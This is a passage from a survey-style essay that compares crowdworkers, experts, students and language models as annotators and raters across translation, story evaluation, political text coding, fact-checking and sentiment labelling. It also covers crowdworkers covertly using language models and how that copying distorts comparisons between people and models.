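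Six professional translators for each language pair highlighted every error they found, up to five per segment (one or more sentences). A major error, such as one that changes the meaning, carried a penalty of 5 points, most minor errors 1 point, and a segment too garbled to analyse 25 points. Crowdworkers and a separate group of professionals also rated the translations from 0 to 6.

Freitag and colleagues treat the ranking from the marked errors as the best available standard. Their published rankings give the following rank correlations with it:

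| Rating method | Raters | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition's 0–100 scale | Researchers and translators for German, crowdworkers for English | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| 0–6 scale | Crowdworkers | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 0–6 scale | Professional translators | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

On the 0–6 scale, crowdworkers and professionals ranked the translations very differently for Chinese. The crowdworkers' top choice was a system that the professionals ranked seventh, and the crowdworkers ranked one of the human translations seventh. The professionals ranked all the human translations above all the machine translations in both language pairs. Their ranking hardly changed when they marked errors instead of using the 0–6 scale.

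The comparison also favors the professionals. Three professionals rated each segment, but only one crowdworker did. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking for Chinese takes about 3,720 ratings per system, even when professionals mark the errors. The crowdworkers supplied about 2,000. For German, the estimate was 951 and the crowdworkers supplied about 1,400, which may partly explain why they did so well. Professional translators also set the standard, so other translators might agree with it partly because they share their preferences.

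The study describes the competition's raters as crowdworkers in several places, but those for German were a mix of researchers and translators. This mixed group ranked the systems less accurately than the crowdworkers who used the 0–6 scale. It also put one human translation last, a version that linguists had made by paraphrasing an existing translation as much as possible. Freitag and colleagues attribute that last place to crowdworkers' preference for literal translations, but the crowdworkers ranked the version fifth, and the professionals ranked it third. After quality checks, the competition had fewer than one rating for every two German segments, so its ranking may simply be noisy.

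For Chinese, the competition's crowdworkers compared each translation with a human translation and did not see the source text, which may have contributed to their poor result. Most of the competition's automatic scoring programs matched the professionals' ranking more closely than the crowdworkers' scores did, much as Narayanan's language model matched the experts more closely than the workers did.

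For Chinese, the gap between the lower-ranked human translation and the best machine translation was 58% of the full range of scores, whether raters marked errors or used the 0–6 scale. Freitag and colleagues argue that marking errors shows the gap between human and machine translation more clearly, but error scores simply cover a wider range. Marking errors may be more useful for judging individual segments, where the two methods correlated at only about 0.5.

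Crowdworkers may have been adequate when translation systems made more obvious mistakes. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting the use of crowdworkers tested older systems, so their findings may not apply to better ones.

### English teachers and crowdworkers

Changing the rating method made more difference for short stories. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, collected 200 stories written by Reddit users and 200 written by GPT-2, an early language model whose stories often strayed from their prompts. Three English teachers and groups of Mechanical Turk workers rated the stories from 1 to 5. The workers came from English-speaking countries and had good records on the platform.

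| Average score, human stories against GPT-2's | Workers, each seeing one kind of story | Workers, seeing both side by side | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.86 to 4.00 against 3.94 | 3.83 against 3.82 | 4.50 against 4.56 |
| Coherence | 3.92 to 4.11 against 3.82 | 3.83 against 3.39 | 4.38 against 3.73 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.46 to 3.71 against 3.44 | 3.49 against 2.70 | 3.82 against 2.54 |
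| Likability | 3.37 to 3.73 against 3.42 | 3.48 against 2.99 | 3.69 against 2.96 |

The ranges come from repeating the task with new workers on three days. Depending on the day, workers could appear to like GPT-2's stories more or less than the human ones. When workers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt side by side, they clearly preferred the human one. The gaps between their ratings of human and GPT-2 stories for coherence, relevance and likability were about two thirds as large as the gaps in the teachers' ratings.

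The same three teachers rated all 400 stories, though not side by side. They rated the human stories a week before GPT-2's, which gave them a standard for comparison that the workers who saw only GPT-2's stories lacked. The teachers also said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on how to use the scale, but most workers rated only one or two. Much of the difference between the teachers' and workers' ratings may therefore come from the design of the task.

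Some of it also came from careless reading. On average, about 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story. When Karpinska and colleagues removed these workers from the second day's results, the average coherence score for human stories rose from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate machine-written text, cites evidence that workers tend to judge the text's form more than its content, which may affect even careful workers' ratings.

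The teachers often disagreed. Their alpha was 0.54 on the relevance of GPT-2's stories, compared with 0.10 for workers who saw only those stories, but it was 0.17 on coherence and −0.07 on likability. Two of the teachers later discussed 60 stories on which they had disagreed strongly, and in about a fifth of cases one of them no longer agreed with their own earlier score. Yet the teachers' average scores over 200 stories clearly separated human writing from GPT-2's, because random errors largely cancel out in averages. The workers in *SummEval* agreed much better, but their average scores could not separate the systems.

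The teachers were not much more expensive, at $187.50 for rating 200 stories compared with $144 for the workers. Three certified teachers hired through the freelance site Upwork cost $262.50 and gave similar results.

All of these studies rely on someone's judgment of what makes a text good. *LongEval* (2023) reports a small trial that largely avoids this problem. The researchers put errors into summaries, so they already knew the right answers when they asked people to find the errors. Mechanical Turk workers with a special qualification and good approval records were right 62% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15. Upwork freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. Both groups had the same task, so the gap probably came from the people, though the freelancers may have been more careful as well as more skilled.

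## Coding political texts and checking news stories

Averaging crowdworkers' judgments has worked much better in political science than in *SummEval*, where it did not make their scores useful for ranking systems. Political scientists often want a party's overall position and care little about any single sentence.

Specialists usually code political texts. The Manifesto Project, the best-known source of coded political texts, has a country expert assign every sentence of a party's election manifesto to one of 56 categories. In *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*, Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016) tested whether crowdworkers could identify parties' policy positions as well as experts.

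### Party positions from single sentences

They used 18 manifestos, containing 18,263 sentences, from the British Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat parties between 1987 and 2010. They thought it impossible to explain 56 categories clearly to workers around the world, so they asked two simpler questions. Workers first decided whether a sentence was about economic policy, social policy or neither. If it was about economic or social policy, workers then rated it on a five-point scale, from very left to very right for economic policy or from liberal to conservative for social policy.

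Workers saw sentences in random order, each with the two sentences before and after it but without the party's name. In an earlier test, coders had rated the same Conservative sentences as more right-wing when they knew the source. The random order let workers code as few sentences as they liked, and it barely affected the results. When experts coded the whole collection in both random and original order, the party positions correlated at 0.98.

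The experts were study authors and doctoral students, and four to six of them coded each manifesto. The crowd was 1,488 people from 49 countries, who made 215,107 judgments through CrowdFlower. Workers had to get 8 of 10 test sentences right to start, and at least 80% of the test sentences hidden in the job to continue. The experts had all agreed on how to code the test sentences, so the screening favored workers who read political text as the experts did.

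Benoit and colleagues pooled the judgments in two ways. The simpler one averages the scores for each sentence, then averages the sentences in a manifesto. The other is a statistical model, in which a worker's answer depends on

worker's sensitivity × (sentence's position + worker's bias)

The model estimates all three, and the manifesto's position, from the pattern of answers. The two methods gave almost the same results, with correlations of 0.96 for economic policy and 0.97 for social policy.

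The crowd placed the parties close to where the experts did. The concordance between the two sets of scores was 0.95 for economic policy and 0.84 for social policy. Concordance is like correlation, but it also falls when the scores differ in level or spread. The crowd also detected Labour's sharp move to the right between 1987 and 1997.

Benoit and colleagues checked crowd coding against outside surveys in which political scientists had placed parties on a scale. They had workers label 7,070 sentences from eight British parties' 2010 manifestos for immigration policy, which the Manifesto Project's categories don't cover. The job took five hours and cost $360. The resulting positions correlated at 0.96 with one survey and 0.94 with another. A repeat two months later, with mostly different workers, gave correlations of 0.94 and 0.91. However, the eight parties included the far-right British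 National Party, and one or two extreme cases can produce a high correlation among so few, so the figures don't show that the crowd could reliably order parties with similar policies.

The method also worked on a technical debate in the European Parliament about subsidies for coal mines. Workers scored the speeches in six languages, and in every language the scores separated the speakers who voted for the subsidies from those who voted against.

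### Noisy sentences and accurate averages

Labels for single sentences were much less dependable, even when experts made them. Six experts coded all 5,444 sentences in the 1987 and 1997 manifestos, and all six chose the same policy area for only 35%. Benoit and colleagues report a kappa of 0.93 for these choices, but the counts in their table give about 0.46. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) reports a similar alpha of 0.45 among the original experts on a sample of 100 sentences. The experts rarely confused economic with social policy. In about 94% of the disagreements between pairs of experts, one assigned the sentence to a policy area and the other assigned it to neither.

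A manifesto's average score can still be accurate because errors that differ between sentences and workers largely cancel out. Suppose a worker's score for an economic sentence is typically wrong by one point, as often too far left as too far right. The average of five workers' scores will typically be wrong by 1/√5, or about 0.45 points, which is a lot on a five-point scale. But if a manifesto has 400 economic sentences, its average draws on 2,000 scores and will typically be wrong by only 1/√2,000, or about 0.02 points.

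Benoit and colleagues collected at least 20 judgments for every sentence in the 1987 and 1997 manifestos, then drew random subsets to see how much the results varied with fewer judgments. It took about 15 workers per sentence to match the precision of the five or six experts, but the improvement levelled off at about five, so they used five for the other manifestos. They warn that shorter documents would probably need more.

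Averaging, like voting, doesn't cancel shared errors, but these errors don't always change the order of the parties. Suppose most workers mistakenly read promises of "efficiency" as right-wing. Parties that make such promises equally often will all shift right by the same amount and keep their order, but a party that makes them more often than its rivals will shift further. Benoit and colleagues found no overall lean in the crowd's sentence scores. Workers avoided the ends of the scale more than experts did, which makes parties look more moderate but need not change their order.

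Errors in yes-or-no labels cancel less completely. Suppose immigration takes up 10% of one party's manifesto and 30% of another's, and a worker labels each sentence correctly 80% of the time, whatever the right answer is. The worker will find about 26% in the first manifesto and 38% in the second, because

measured share = 0.2 + 0.6 × true share

Longer manifestos would not fix this. Even with a fifth of the labels wrong, the measured shares would correlate almost perfectly with the true shares across many parties. A high correlation for whole documents is therefore weak evidence that the sentence labels are good enough to train a classifier.

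Averaging can strengthen a weak signal but cannot create one, which is why it did not help in *SummEval*.

### News stories rated from the headline

A fact-checker has to reach a verdict on each story, so a crowd's errors can cancel only across the people rating the same story. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested this approach on 207 articles that Facebook's software had selected because they were widely shared, likely to be misleading, or about politics or health. Each of 1,128 American Mechanical Turk workers read only the headline and opening sentence of 20 articles and answered seven questions related to the accuracy of each. The researchers averaged the answers. Half of the workers also saw the publisher's web domain.

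Three professional fact-checkers, hired through Upwork, researched every article for up to 30 minutes. They often disagreed. When asked to choose between "true", "misleading", "false" and "can't tell", all three chose the same answer for 49.3% of articles, and each chose a different answer for 8.7%. Their overall agreement had a kappa of 0.38. Their accuracy ratings correlated at 0.69 on non-political articles and 0.56 on political ones.

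More workers favored the Democrats than the Republicans, so Allen and colleagues formed politically balanced panels. The crowd figures below are for panels that saw each story's publisher.

| Accuracy ratings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One fact-checker with another | 0.62 |
| 8 workers with the average of the three fact-checkers | 0.58 |
| 22 workers with the average of the three fact-checkers | 0.66 |
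| Four journalists' average with the average of the three fact-checkers | 0.81 |

Allen and colleagues conclude that a small crowd can match fact-checkers, since 0.58 is not significantly below 0.62 and 0.66 is significantly above it. But they correlated the crowd's ratings with the average of three fact-checkers' ratings, which is less noisy than one fact-checker's ratings and so easier to correlate with. If the three fact-checkers' ratings were about equally spread out, a correlation of 0.66 with their average implies a correlation of about 0.57 with each one. The panel of 22 therefore did slightly worse than a single fact-checker, and much worse than the four journalists, who had fact-checked the same articles.

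That is still a good result, given that workers spent an average of 36 seconds on each article and ten ratings cost only about $0.90. When a panel of 26 rated one article that the fact-checkers considered true and one that they didn't, it scored the true one higher 86% of the time. With a single cut-off score for "true", such a panel correctly classified about 83% of the articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74% of the others. Allen and colleagues stress that individual workers often misjudged headlines even when the panel did well.

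Workers agreed more with the fact-checkers if they were Democrats rather than Republicans, knew more about politics, or scored higher on a test of reflective thinking. Using only one of these groups did not significantly improve a 26-person panel's agreement with the fact-checkers, but it roughly halved the number of workers needed to match the correlation between fact-checkers.

### Fresh stories from unreliable sites

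Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) found in *Moderating with the Mob* that crowds did worse than professional fact-checkers. Two members of the team, Sanderson and Tucker (2021), compare the designs of the two studies in *A Modest Ox*.

| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 207, from mainstream and low-quality sources | 135 popular ones, all from low-quality sources |
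| Age when rated | Often months or years | Under 72 hours |
| What lay people read | Headline and opening sentence | Full article |
| How the researchers combined answers | Average accuracy rating | Most common answer, or machine learning |

About 90 American adults evaluated each new story. The benchmark was 72.8%, the rate at which one fact-checker agreed with the most common answer of the others. The crowd's most common answer agreed with the fact-checkers less than 63% of the time for random and politically balanced crowds, and up to 64% for crowds with high political knowledge. The best machine-learning methods reached 68%, which was 1.4 points below the 69.4% benchmark for the set of articles they were tested on.

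The studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. Sanderson and Tucker think the choice of articles could explain much of the gap in results, since their unpublished research found that ordinary people judge news from mainstream sources more accurately. Timing may also matter, because fact-checking organizations had often not yet covered the new stories. The professionals in this study relied on internet research and did not call original sources, so usual fact-checking practice might have set a higher benchmark.

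Martel, Allen and colleagues (2023) review the research in *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* and take the more optimistic view, though three of the four researchers had worked on the Facebook study. Social media companies have since made more use of crowds. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* describes how X and Meta introduced Community Notes, a form of crowdsourced fact-checking, and argues that misinformation is harder to moderate than spam. Results from panels that are assigned articles may not apply to such systems. Allen and colleagues gave each worker a random set of articles, and warn that organized groups could more easily manipulate a system in which users choose what to rate.

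### Fourteen political coding tasks in 2026

Nakamura and colleagues compared crowdworkers with language models on yes-or-no tasks from 14 published political science studies, such as judging whether a passage from a United Nations speech presents climate change as a security threat. The three researchers, who are doctoral students in political science, provided the human standard themselves by labelling 100 texts per task without training or discussion. Thirteen language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, also labelled 100 texts per task.

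The researchers then recruited 165 Americans through the platform CloudResearch Connect. Each person labelled 20 texts for one task, using the same instructions. Half were the texts the models had agreed on most, and half were those they had agreed on least. The table shows scores for six of the tasks, all based on these 20 texts.

| Alpha with the doctoral students | Models | Workers |
|---|---|---|
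| Higher taxes, in survey answers about climate policy | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Enforcement of smoking bans, in newspapers | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Attacks on an opponent, in messages from an election experiment | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Climate change as a security threat, in UN speeches | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Finance, in summaries of European Parliament legislation | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Western dysfunction, in descriptions of state-media videos | 0.22 | 0.43 |
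| Average of all 14 tasks | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The models agreed with the students more than the workers did on 11 of the 14 tasks. On one of the other three, about gun control, the models and the workers had almost the same negative alpha. The students are an imperfect standard, since their alpha with one another over the full 100 texts was below 0.4 on seven tasks. GPT-5.5 helped write the instructions, which may have made them easier for models to follow.

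Five political scientists with doctorates and relevant expertise labelled the same texts for two of the tasks, on climate security and on the conditions attached to World Bank loans.

| Agreement with these specialists (%) | Texts on which models agreed | Texts that divided the models |
|---|---|---|
| Other specialists | 93 | 60 |
| Doctoral students | 90 | 56 |
| Models | 90 | 56 |
| Workers | 68 | 66 |

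The workers did worse than the other coders on texts that the others found easy. They may have been careless, although they had passed attention checks. The instructions may also have been too technical for them. The climate task's instructions used "UNSC" for the UN Security Council and described one type of borderline case as lacking "security jurisdiction", terms a political scientist would understand more easily. On the disputed texts, workers agreed with the specialists slightly more often than the specialists agreed with one another, but with so few texts this could be chance.

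Clearer instructions improved agreement within each group on one task, which asked whether advisers to US presidents during Cold War crises were discussing an adversary's domestic politics. With more precise definitions and rules for mixed cases, alpha rose from 0.05 to 0.36 among the workers and from 0.27 to 0.64 among the students. The workers' agreement with the students rose from 60% to 66%, but the increase was not significant.

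Nakamura and colleagues scored each worker separately, whereas Benoit and colleagues and Allen and colleagues pooled their workers' judgments. If workers who each match specialists 68% of the time made independent errors, the majority answer of eleven workers would match specialists about 90% of the time, as often as the models did. The Nakamura study is therefore good evidence that a recent model labels political text better than a typical crowdworker, but not that it does better than a panel of crowdworkers.

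On 100 sentences from the British manifestos, the strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, also agreed with the original experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another (alpha of about 0.44 versus 0.45). But agreement on single sentences doesn't guarantee an equally accurate estimate of a party's position. The biases of 1,488 workers partly cancel out, whereas the biases of a single model that labels every sentence affect the whole manifesto.

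## Restaurant reviews labelled by crowds, students, a language model and experts

Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026, *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*) had crowdworkers, students, a language model and an expert label the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. They trained the same models on each set of labels and tested them on 924 other sentences that two experts had labelled. The source of the labels hardly affected the models' results when annotators only had to say what a sentence praised or criticized, but affected them a lot when annotators also had to mark the relevant words.

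### Two versions of the task

One sentence in the collection reads "Das Essen geschmackvoll, der Wein ein lecker Tröpfchen" (roughly, "The food tasty, the wine a delicious drop"). In the easy version of the task, annotators choose from five categories (food, service, ambience, price and general impression) and mark the opinion as positive, negative or neutral. Wine counts as food, so the correct answer is the single label "food, positive".

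In the hard version, annotators also mark the words that name what the writer is judging. The same sentence then needs two labels, one for "Essen" and one for "Wein", both "food, positive". When a sentence has no such words, as in "Furztrocken" ("Dry as dust"), annotators mark none and label it "food, negative".

Fifteen crowdworkers from Prolific and fifteen students of computing-related subjects did each version. Everyone read guidelines and watched a short video, then labelled 200 sentences. Three people in each group labelled each sentence, and the researchers kept the majority labels. In the hard version, the marked words had to match too.

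The language model was the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. It received 30 labelled examples and answered five times with some randomness, and the researchers again kept the majority labels.

The table gives agreement as the average F1 between pairs of annotators or, for Gemma, between pairs of runs. The models' scores are F1 on the experts' test labels. All values are out of 100.

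| | Crowd | Students | Gemma 3 | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy version: agreement | 79.0 | 63.4 | 97.2 | – |
| Easy version: Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 85.6 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 86.4 |
| Hard version: agreement | 32.4 | 50.5 | 90.2 | – |
| Hard version: number of labels | 1,040 | 1,092 | 1,405 | 1,426 |
| Hard version: Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 65.5 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 71.5 |
| Hard version: MvP | 51.3 | 56.8 | 60.7 | 64.0 |
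| Hard version: Gemma 3, shown 50 examples | 58.6 | 62.3 | 65.6 | 63.4 |

On the easy version, expert labels improved the Llama model's score by less than a point over crowd labels. On the hard version, the gain was six points with Llama and almost 13 with MvP, a method that prompts a smaller model in several ways and takes a vote of its answers. But switching from MvP to Llama and keeping the crowd labels would have raised the score slightly more, by 14 points.

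Donhauser and colleagues conclude that models did about equally well on the hard version with crowd, student and Gemma labels. Their results contradict this for the crowd labels, which produced the lowest score with all four methods, about four to six points below the students' labels.

### Marking the words

The crowdworkers often marked too many words or only fragments of a phrase. Some split multi-word phrases into one-word labels, and the workers were inconsistent about sentences that name nothing. As with disease names and laboratory tests, workers who had all understood a sentence could mark different words, and the vote then discarded all their labels.

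This probably explains much of why the crowd's vote produced 27% fewer labels than the expert in the hard version. In the easy version, the vote produced slightly more (1,282 against 1,244), so lay readers had little trouble telling what a review was about. However, different workers labelled the two versions.

Missing labels cannot fully explain the weaker models, because the students' vote lost almost as many labels as the crowd's but produced better models. The crowd's agreement also ranged from 20 to 62 across the five batches of sentences. With only three workers per batch, one person who misunderstood the task would spoil two of the three pairwise comparisons, so a different fifteen workers might have done noticeably better or worse.

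Gemma's runs agreed with one another far more than the people in any group did, but Llama scored lower with Gemma's labels than with the students' in both versions. Five runs of the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Gemma's labels gave the best result only when Gemma used them as examples, and Donhauser and colleagues suspect this is because the same model both produced and used the labels.

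### The annotators and their costs

The "expert" training labels came from one doctoral student, who had helped curate the collection's original labels and then revised them. The student accepted 1,333 labels, changed 92 and deleted 10. These labels had gone through more rounds of work than the crowd's, so the comparison doesn't show how well an expert would label reviews from scratch.

Part of the expert's advantage may also have come from knowing the project's conventions. The two experts who made the test labels had to decide, for example, how to treat job titles and references to national cuisines. Their agreement on the hard version rose from 63 in the first batch to 77 in the last as they discussed their differences. Each crowdworker labelled only one batch and worked independently.

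Two students misread the instructions for the easy version and marked every category that a sentence didn't mention as neutral instead of leaving it blank. The researchers kept these answers as a typical example of annotator error, and agreement in two batches fell to about 50. The majority vote seems to have corrected most of the errors, because models trained on the students' labels did as well as the others. The researchers then added a warning to the crowdworkers' form, which may be why the crowdworkers agreed more than the students did on this version.

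Labels from three crowdworkers cost about £0.41 per sentence in total, including platform fees, and each crowd study took at most two days. The students worked for course credit, and collecting their labels took several weeks. Donhauser and colleagues estimate that Gemma costs at most $0.0025 per sentence on a researcher's own hardware, while GPT-5.2 Pro, a leading commercial model, would cost about $0.36. The expert's revision took several hours, but Donhauser and colleagues don't report what it cost.

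The researchers also acknowledge that some students or workers may have used language models despite instructions not to use outside help. The same is now possible in most crowdsourcing studies, and language models have also become an alternative to crowdworkers for labelling.

### Language models as annotators

In an early and influential comparison, *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave the same written instructions to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and to Mechanical Turk workers with good records. The annotators labelled 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about how social media companies moderate content. They judged, for instance, whether a tweet was relevant to the subject or supported repealing a US law on platforms' liability.

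ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the workers' on average. It cost less than a third of a cent per label, about a thirtieth of the workers' price. The researchers measured accuracy against the labels of trained political science students and counted only texts on which two students had agreed, so the scores leave out many of the harder cases. Only two workers labelled each text, so the study did not test how a larger panel would have done by majority vote.

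Two workers gave the same label 56% of the time, and two trained students did so 79% of the time. Two runs of ChatGPT matched 91% or 97% of the time, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed, but as with Gemma, this is agreement between runs of the same model. ChatGPT's accuracy was much lower, at 59% to 83% on the yes-or-no questions about relevance.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, looked for errors in human labels. They used four existing datasets in which people had judged whether one text supports another. Four language models relabelled 160 examples from each dataset. Where the models' combined answer differed from the original label, two experts from the research team reviewed the example without seeing either answer. The experts found errors in 6% to 21% of the original labels, depending on the dataset. In one example, a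 text described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016, but annotators had marked "She is the nominee in 2016" as unsupported.

After these corrections, the models' combined F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.83. But the experts reviewed only the disputed labels, so a correction could only help the models, and any mistake the models shared with the original annotators stayed in the answer key. The outcome of the disputes is more informative than the rise in F1. On the published error rates, the experts sided with the models in a little under half of the disputes, so the original annotators were right slightly more often.

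Mechanical Turk workers did much worse on the same material. Three workers labelled each of 400 examples, with a kappa of only 0.07. By majority vote, they labelled 76% of the examples as supported, compared with roughly 37% in the original labels, which suggests that many workers did not look closely for errors. GPT-4's labels from four differently worded prompts agreed with a kappa of 0.71. The experts' kappa on the disputed cases rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after discussion.

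Nahum and colleagues deliberately did little screening of workers, although they rejected careless answers. Workers who labelled more examples were more accurate, either because they improved with practice or because the careful ones stayed. The 1,200 crowd labels cost $572, while running GPT-4 with one prompt cost about $4.50.

When the researchers reversed training labels that contradicted the models' high-confidence predictions, a classifier's performance improved by up to 4%. Reversing labels at random did not help.

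### Specialist fields

Labelling in both of these studies required little professional knowledge. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on labels that specialists in finance, law and biomedicine had agreed on. The models received the annotation guidelines but no worked examples. The table gives the highest accuracy any single model reached on each task, measured on 200 items.

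| Field | What the annotator decides | Options | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | How two people, companies or other entities are related | 22 | 73.0 |
| Finance | Whether a sentence signals looser or tighter monetary policy, or neither | 3 | 74.0 |
| Law | Which type of clause a contract passage is | 32 | 87.0 |
| Law | What function a passage serves in a court decision | 7 | 47.5 |
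| Biomedicine | Whether part of a COVID-19 abstract gives background, purpose, method, findings or something else | 5 | 84.5 |

The best models fell between 13 and 52.5 points short of the specialists' agreed labels. Individual specialists would also sometimes differ from the agreed label, so the gap between a model and one specialist is probably smaller. Tseng and colleagues did not measure how often specialists differed from it. They also did not test crowdworkers, because they doubted that crowdworkers could produce satisfactory labels in these fields.

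Asking the models to reason step by step before answering lowered their average accuracy slightly. Accuracy and agreement both rose when groups of three models discussed each item, reading one another's answers and reasons before labelling it again. But one of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely changed its answer, even when another model had the right one. By the second round, the models agreed almost perfectly on every task, although they still made mistakes.

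All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models perform. In the 2026 comparison of political coding, the strongest models agreed with experts about as much as the experts agreed with one another.

### Crowdworkers who use language models

Workers earn more if they finish faster, so they have a reason to let a language model do the work. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, checked whether workers on Mechanical Turk were doing this about six months after ChatGPT's release. They paid 44 workers a dollar per summary to condense medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to detect machine-written summaries, using summaries from ChatGPT and human ones from an earlier study.

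The classifier labelled 21 of the 46 summaries as machine-written, or 15 with a stricter cut-off, which gives the often-quoted range of 33% to 46%. The sample was small, and with the margins of error the true share could be between 20% and 61%. Records of the workers' keystrokes supported the result, as the classifier labelled all five summaries that contained no pasted text as human-written.

In a follow-up on Prolific, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, put the share of machine-written summaries at about a third. They then tested ways to reduce it in an experiment with 720 workers. They estimated that 28% of summaries were machine-written when workers faced no restrictions. The estimate fell to 16% when they asked workers directly not to use a language model and showed the abstract as an image, which made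 it harder to copy. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a model was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 with the clearest signs of use admitted it.

The machine-written summaries were better in one respect, keeping 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords compared with 31% for the human ones. They were also much more similar to one another, which may be acceptable to someone who just wants good summaries, but not to someone studying how people summarize.

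Later reports suggest that the practice has continued. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a laboratory where up to 45% of submissions showed obvious signs of language model use. One answer included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Zhang, Xu and Alvero surveyed about 800 Prolific users, and nearly a third said they had used language models for some of their survey work.

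Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had seen signs of language model use in them. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew better what to look for. Most of the 44 removed the suspect answers, but about one in seven kept some without marking them. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

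Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors hired to help improve OpenAI's models also used AI to do their work and lost their jobs for it.

The main dissent comes from the industry. Phelim Bradley, the chief executive of Prolific, says his company tested 5,200 participants on ten platforms and detected AI agents in at most 1% of responses on every type of platform except Mechanical Turk. Prolific has an interest in this result. The result also covers only agents that complete a survey on their own, so many people could still be pasting questions into a chatbot. Bradley adds that when the company ran real agents through the survey, they scored at least as well as the average person on nearly every measure of quality. Ordinary quality checks would therefore not catch them.

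### What counts as a human baseline

Most of this evidence concerns written answers. Workers who choose from a list have less to gain from a language model, because a click takes only seconds, and nobody has measured language model use as carefully for these tasks. Researchers still take precautions. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) had crowdworkers label posts about well-being. The researchers banned AI, blocked known browser agents and flagged anyone who copied text, but acknowledged that no set of safeguards is complete.

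Even moderate use of language models by crowdworkers can distort a comparison between people and models. Suppose that on a yes-or-no task, unaided workers are right 70% of the time, a language model is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The model will match a worker's label on 66% of items. If workers secretly copy the model's answer 30% of the time, it will match on 76%. When a researcher uses the workers' labels as the answer key, the copying will raise the model's measured accuracy by ten percentage points. With three workers per item, at least two will have copied the model on about 22% of items, and the majority vote on those items will be the model's answer.

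Using a model openly has a similar effect. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers took part in an experiment on labelling with a language model's suggestions. The suggestions moved workers' labels closer to the model's, and models scored higher when evaluated against those labels.

A researcher cannot reliably find answers copied from a language model by looking for workers who disagree with the rest. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced one human annotator at a time with a language model and tested whether the group's agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, stayed about the same. It did for film ratings, so a worker who copied the model's ratings would not have stood out. The test could not establish this for judgments of political statements, but that does not prove that the model changed the level of agreement.

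In the example above, copying also raises the workers' accuracy, from 70% to 76%. Secretly using a good model would therefore tend to make a weak crowd look better, so it is unlikely to explain a crowd's poor results. Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting and checked for bots, and their workers still agreed with the human standard less than the models did. In the restaurant study, the crowdworkers' low agreement on the hard version suggests that few of them used a capable model, since Gemma's runs agreed almost three times as well. Their good agreement on the easy version is harder to interpret.

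Recent findings that crowds match experts need more caution, because some workers may have used a language model. Studies from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are much safer evidence of what crowds can do unaided, but they used older platforms and a different pool of workers.

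## Screening, instructions and training for crowdworkers

Some of the crowdworkers described so far had to pass a test and practise before starting work, while others needed only a good record on the platform. Several experiments measure how much better crowdworkers do when researchers screen and train them. Most of these experiments predate ChatGPT, so few workers could have passed a test by pasting it into a language model.

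### Marking who did what to whom

Linguists label the roles in a sentence, which show who did what to whom, when, where and why. Traditional labelling schemes use fixed lists of roles and large dictionaries of verbs, so they need experts. QA-SRL, a newer scheme, replaces role names with everyday questions. In one example sentence, Perry called for an official's resignation and, when she did not resign, "cut funding to a program she ran". For the verb "cut", a worker might write "Who cut something?" and highlight "Perry", then write "Why was something cut by someone?" and highlight "she did not resign".

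*Large-Scale QA-SRL Parsing* (2018) describes a large collection of such labels from untrained Mechanical Turk workers. One worker wrote all the questions for a verb, and others checked them. The writer earned extra for each additional question, as an incentive to be thorough. Even so, the workers missed about 30% of the roles, as Roit, Klein and colleagues found in *Controlled Crowdsourcing for High-Quality QA-SRL Annotation* (2019). They therefore designed a stricter procedure:

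1. Open a trial round to everyone and contact the workers who do reasonably well.
2. Give these workers short guidelines and two practice rounds of 15 verbs each. After each round, email them detailed feedback on their mistakes and missed answers.
3. Keep the best workers (11 of the 30 who trained).
4. Have two workers independently write questions and highlight answers for each verb.
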